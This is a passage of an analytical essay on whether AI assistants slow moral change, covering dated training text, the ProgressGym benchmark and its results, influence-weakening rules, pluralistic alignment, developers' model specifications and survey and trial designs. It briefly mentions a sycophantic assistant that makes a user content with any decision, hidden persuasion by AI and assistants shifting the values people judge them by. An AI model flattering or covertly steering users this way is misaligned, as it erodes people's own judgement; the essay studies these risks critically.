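Developers could also keep the old text but attach a date to each document, so that the model learns which views belong to which period. In the earlier example about wives' obedience, adding a recent date to the old-fashioned question would cut a perfectly fitted model's yes answers from 69% to 10%. A single model trained on dated text could also learn how morals have changed, which researchers can see by comparing vintage models.

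Real models are far from this ideal, since they understate past changes in values even when the prompt gives the dates. Training on consistently dated text might help, but the dates would need to be accurate, and a 1990 reprint of a Victorian sermon could easily be labelled as an example of 1990 values.

### Filtering out model-written text

Developers can mark what their models write by having them choose between near-equivalent words in a pattern set by a secret key. Software with the key can later recognise the text and leave it out of training. This works only if developers cooperate, and rewriting a passage weakens the mark.

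Developers have to rely on detectors to find model-written text that isn't marked. If 24% of pages contain model-written text, filtering with the hypothetical detector described earlier would reduce that share to about 6% and discard one in twenty human-written pages. If those discarded human-written pages came mostly from people writing in a second language, the training data would also lose some of their moral views.

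Filtering model-written text out of training data probably protects the variety of views more than the pace of change. In the DeepMind equations, assistants that learned from each other's text became more alike, but this did not slow change in the average user's views. Filtering also can't remove opinions that people picked up from a model and then expressed in their own words.

### ProgressGym

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of data, models and tests, is the most ambitious attempt to teach models how human values change. Its aim, called "progress alignment", is for AI systems to learn this from history instead of learning only what people value now.

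They collected 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022. It includes early printed English books and works from the Library of Congress, but roughly two thirds of its characters come from a collection of legal documents. They then further trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the text of one century at a time. Nine centuries and two sizes gave 18 historical models, which stand in for the people of each period.

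These models are not strictly vintage, because Llama 3 was already trained on modern text. Another modern model also cleaned the old documents and put them into modern English. A sample answer from the thirteenth-century model includes the line "in many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God", which sounds more like an encyclopedia than a medieval king's subject.

The formal set-up is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices made when the true state of things is hidden. Here the hidden state $s_n$ is what people value in century n. The AI system takes an action $a_n$, which is to ask a question, and observes an answer $\omega_n$:

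$$\omega_n\sim O(\cdot\mid s_n,a_n),\qquad s_{n+1}\sim T(\cdot\mid s_n,a_n)$$

The function O gives the probability of each answer, and T describes how values change by the next century, possibly under the AI's influence. U scores the result. To compare the values of two models, Qiu and colleagues asked each one 5,104 moral questions, summarised its answers as 19 numbers, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two lists.

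There are three tasks:

| Task | What earns a high score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | The AI matches the values of the current century | 8 |
| Predict | The AI matches the values of later centuries | 45 |
| Coevolve | The simulated people, who also learn from the AI, end up close to later centuries | 45 |

In the Coevolve task, each century's simulated people are trained partly on the next century's historical model and partly on the AI's answers. In the formal definition, the AI learns from the people it has influenced, but in the printed procedure it learns from the original historical models, which would leave out half of the feedback loop.

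### Following against forecasting

The researchers compared two approaches. "Lifelong" methods train the AI on each century's preferences as they arrive. "Extrapolative" methods forecast future preferences and train on the forecast. Each approach used either reinforcement learning with a reward model, as described earlier, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the preferences without a separate reward model. The table gives the better result where there were two variants:

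| Method | Follow (of 8) | Predict (of 45) | Coevolve (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, reward model | 4.3 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
| First-order forecast, reward model | 6.2 | 27.2 | Failed |
| Second-order forecast, reward model | 6.8 | 29.5 | Failed |
| Lifelong, DPO | 7.0 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| First-order forecast, DPO | 6.9 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Second-order forecast, DPO | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

A method that makes no predictions got the best score on the prediction task. Forecasting helped when used with a reward model, but the result was still worse than following with DPO without forecasting. On the Coevolve task, the best forecasting method beat the best lifelong one by only 0.3 points out of 45. The two failures on that task happened because training damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. There is no score for a population without an AI, so the results do not show whether any method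 prevented a slowdown in moral change.

Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". They ran the tests only on the smaller models and found that the historical models had limited ability to reflect past trends in values. On one group of moral questions, the models for all nine centuries gave very similar answers, which makes high scores easier to reach.

The forecasting rule itself is also crude. It records each preference between two answers as +1 or −1 and continues the sequence. According to the paper's theorem, the first-order method draws a straight line one century ahead, and the second-order method draws a curve two centuries ahead:

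$$\hat\omega_{n+1}=2\omega_n-\omega_{n-1},\qquad \hat\omega_{n+2}=6\omega_n-8\omega_{n-1}+3\omega_{n-2}$$

The straight line always keeps the sign of the latest preference, so it never predicts a change of mind that hasn't already happened. The curve can do worse. Suppose people in the eighteenth century prefer an answer defending slavery (−1), while people in the nineteenth and twentieth prefer one condemning it (+1 both times). The forecast for the twenty-second century is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, a strong preference for the defence of slavery. The curve treats a change that has levelled off as one that is about to reverse. (The paper's definition of the method uses one order fewer than its theorem. Under that definition, the first-order method just repeats current preferences and the second-order one draws a straight line.)

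### A trend is not a justification

Even a perfect forecast of future values would not show that they are better than today's. If the share of Bangladeshis who call army rule "very bad" kept falling at the same rate, it would reach about 8% by 2040. An assistant trained to anticipate this change would encourage people to accept army rule.

Qiu and colleagues say their approach is strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. It is neutral about which values to favour, since nobody told the system to prefer equality or religion. But they count closeness to later centuries as progress, which assumes that later is better. By that measure, a century that brought back torture would count as an advance.

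Their stronger argument is that an assistant matched to a forecast responds to the values people would have had without it, and so avoids holding them back. On this view, forecasting is meant to cancel the AI's effect on their values. A developer could pursue this more modest aim by forecasting only as far as the present, to make up for the age of the training data.

Matching an assistant to a forecast of public opinion would go wrong when opinion reverses. Suppose a developer in 2022 had extended the average rise in support for same-sex marriage, 1.7 points a year, to 2026. The forecast would have been about 78%, but actual support was 65%. Assuming that support would stay at its 2022 level of 71% would have been much closer. An assistant matched to the forecast might also have raised support, making the forecast look better than it was.

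The researchers also acknowledge that nearly all of the text is in English and that the mix of sources changes from century to century, so a shift from sermons to court records could look like a moral change. They doubt that forecasting can produce new moral concepts, which seem to drive much moral change. They suggest using AI to help with moral philosophy instead, though developers would still lack an agreed test of the results.

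Tianyi Alex Qiu, ProgressGym's project lead, later co-led *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which looked for the feedback loop in real chats instead of trying to prevent it. More recent proposals focus on how much influence an assistant should have. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that developers should treat people's preferences as something their systems help to form. They distinguish passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. For example, an assistant that helps someone avoid an awkward phone call every evening might satisfy a passing want while slowly weakening his commitment to being a good son. Among other conditions, they propose that a person should endorse any change in their values on reflection, and that the change should not result from manipulation. This standard is sensible, but people increasingly reflect with an assistant's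 help.

### An assistant that weakens its own pull

Developers can reduce some unwanted influence by correcting status quo bias, and paired questions like the Waterloo team's would test whether they had succeeded. Tomašev and colleagues propose something more general, which is to weaken an assistant's pull whenever the user's values, V, are far from those that suit current conditions, E:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=-\eta\,\alpha\,\lVert V-E\rVert^2+r(\alpha_0-\alpha)$$

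Here α is the strength of the pull, α₀ its normal level, η how sharply it reacts to a mismatch, and r how quickly it recovers. If the distance between V and E stays at d, the pull settles at

$$\alpha=\frac{r}{r+\eta d^2}\,\alpha_0$$

It falls to half its normal strength when ηd² equals r, and returns to normal once the user has caught up.

In a simulation of a sudden change in conditions, users stayed close to their old values when the assistant's pull on them was strong and constant. Weakening the pull let them adapt, but the assistant's picture of them remained out of date, so it drew them back when the pull returned. Having the assistant also update its picture faster during the mismatch largely solved this problem.

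The rule would do much less about slow moral change, because it depends on the square of the distance. At the paper's default settings, steady drift leaves users 0.08 units behind conditions, while one of its simulated shocks moves conditions by 0.8 units, so the rule reacts a hundred times more strongly to the shock. A developer could raise η to address gradual change, but the assistant would then lose nearly all its influence in a crisis, including any good influence.

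The larger problem is that nobody can observe E. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether she should give up her job to care for her father. To apply the rule, the assistant would need to know which values about family duty would serve her best in today's conditions, which is close to what she is asking. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to use proxy signals. One possible proxy is her own satisfaction, but a sycophantic assistant could make her satisfied with any decision. Another is what most people now do, but relying on this would push her towards the majority.

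Even her current values are hard to observe. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often form preferences while answering a question, so the wording can change the answer. An assistant that kept checking whether her values had changed might change them by asking.

The rule also treats good and bad changes in conditions the same way, as the paper notes. In the earlier example of a brief scare, it would weaken the assistant's pull just when that pull was protecting a minority's rights.

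Faster updating on its own avoids some of these difficulties, because the assistant only has to track the user. At the default settings, doubling the assistant's learning rate cuts the lag it adds from 20 steps to 10. Tomašev and colleagues warn that very rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth. It could also make an assistant agree too quickly with whatever its user said last.

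### More than one set of values

Another approach is for models to stop giving everyone the same outlook. Tomašev and colleagues summarise three versions from a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and others, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers, let users steer it towards a chosen perspective, or give each answer as often as the population holds it. These three versions would affect moral change quite differently.

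According to the earlier equation for a norm spreading from person to person, a model that matches the population's views barely slows a new norm. But the developer would need current surveys on every issue, because a model matched to old surveys would again lag behind the population.

Presenting the range of answers has a larger effect. Suppose the model gives a new norm and an old one equal space, however many people support each. In the same equation, if people again get 5% of their moral learning from the model, support for the new norm rises from 1% to about 3.5% in a single step, because the model introduces it to many people who would never have heard of it. Later, equal space holds the new norm back because the model keeps presenting the old one, and support levels off at about 80%. Equal space would help a cruel new norm just as much as a good one.

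The method also requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable. In 1988, when few Americans supported a right to same-sex marriage, a developer could easily have left that view out, and the method would then have protected the majority view.

A model that users can steer lets them choose its perspective and preserves differences between groups. However, most people would probably choose one close to their own, and the model would then mainly reinforce what they already thought.

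Developers can also ask the public what principles a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues gathered principles through public deliberation and trained a model on them. Tomašev and colleagues report that the model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard tests, such as mathematics. This shows that public input need not make a model less capable. But the experiment did not test how the model would affect moral change, and principles gathered in one year would tie the model to that year's views unless the developer consulted the public again. People consulted later may also have formed some of their views with a model's help.

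### What the developers have written down

The two best-known statements of how a model should behave are Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both companies expect to revise them. Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 and presents it as its current thinking, which will evolve (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) call the Model Spec a "living document". The latest update listed there, dated August 18, 2026, clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and removed guidance for older models.

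Even frequent revisions like these can leave a document's moral positions unchanged. In the DeepMind equations, developers' values slow the long-run pace of people's moral change only if those values do not keep changing as conditions change. A useful record of revisions would therefore list which moral positions changed and why.

Anthropic relies heavily on its models' judgement. In passages that Tomašev and colleagues quote, the company's constitution warns that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement "can adapt to novel situations". This should make a model less likely to apply an old rule to circumstances its writers never imagined. But a model's judgement also comes from its training, so it could contain the same old assumptions, which would be harder to find and correct there than in a written rule.

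OpenAI has put more emphasis on staying neutral. The first Model Spec, in 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (*On OpenAI's Model Spec*). A later version has a principle called "Seek the truth together" and lets users and developers override most of the guidelines (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* discusses the major revision that followed the first version, including its rules on objectivity and on presenting views from across the range of opinion.

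The original default could slow moral change if a user talked to the assistant instead of a sister who would have argued with them, even though the default looks like a safeguard against influence. An assistant that seeks the truth with its user might at least raise the sister's argument.

### Who chooses the direction

A developer who tries to advance values has to decide which changes count as progress. Companies currently make that decision themselves. Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) "the final authority on our vision for Claude". *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a hierarchy with Anthropic at the top, then the businesses that use Claude in their products, then ordinary users.

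Public scrutiny is one check on this power. The constitution runs to more than 20,000 words, and Anthropic says it wrote the text mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that if Anthropic thinks the public will find the document inaccessible, it should have produced a version better suited to them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's aim as AI that "more people can access, understand, and help shape". In the text quoted on Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, OpenAI promises to keep updating the Spec based on "feedback and lessons from serving users across the world", though the company still decides what to do with that feedback.

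*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the more basic objection that companies speak of benefiting humanity without acknowledging how much people differ. Companies would also have a commercial incentive to promote values that made their users more comfortable relying on AI, and they might sincerely regard this as progress.

A developer that does nothing still influences people's values, because a model trained on old text and cautious ratings favours some values over others. The developer can reduce a known bias without deciding which policies are good, for example by testing whether the model gives different advice about the same policy when it is new and when it is already in place, then correcting the difference. Extrapolating values or writing progressive positions into a model gives the developer much more control over which values people end up with. That would need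 a correspondingly stronger justification, especially since a company could use the same control to reverse moral change.

### Watching for a slowdown

Before choosing a remedy, developers and governments would need to know whether models are slowing moral change. Comparing models' answers with opinion surveys each year would measure this more directly than the measure of diversity in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*.

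Researchers could put the questions from Gallup or the World Values Survey to every widely used model each year. They would need to phrase each question in several ways and include some requests for advice, since a model's advice can differ from its stated opinions. If they kept copies of old models, they could also put newly written questions to them. Anthropic has said it will be open about where Claude's behaviour departs from what the company intended, for example in the reports it publishes with new models, and those reports would be a natural place for the survey results.

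The gap between models and the public would show whether models are out of date, but not whether they influence anyone. For that, researchers could estimate

$$y_{t+1}-y_t=a+b\,(q_t-y_t)$$

where y is the share of the public holding a view, q is how often models express it, and a is the change that would have happened anyway. If b is positive, opinion tends to move towards the models. Suppose models express support for same-sex marriage 78% of the time, public support is 65%, and b is 0.05. The pull would then be 0.65 points a year. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so researchers would have to combine many issues over many years.

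A positive b could also mean that models resemble young people, whose views are spreading for other reasons. Comparing heavy users with similar people who rarely use models would help to separate the two explanations. Without that comparison, growing agreement between models and the public might look like success even if people had moved towards the models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls this "performative target shift", in which AI systems change the values people use to evaluate them.

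Randomised trials would give better evidence of cause. Asking people to give up AI for years is unrealistic, so a trial could instead give them versions of the same assistant that differ only in how recent their moral outlook is. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For an effect of 0.1, that is roughly 1,570 per group. For one as small as the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of hidden persuasion, it is about 13,600.

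Because users also influence their friends, it would be better to assign whole towns or colleges to each version. People in the same community tend to think alike, so each additional person adds less information. With 200 participants per community and 2% of the variation in views lying between communities, the trial would need about five times as many people as one that assigned individuals. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would then take around 40 communities per group.

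Such a trial would be expensive, but a large AI company could easily afford it. Keeping it going for several years would be harder, because participants would try other assistants and developers would release new models. Researchers would also have to decide whether to include teenagers, whose views are the most likely to change permanently but who are the hardest group to justify experimenting on.
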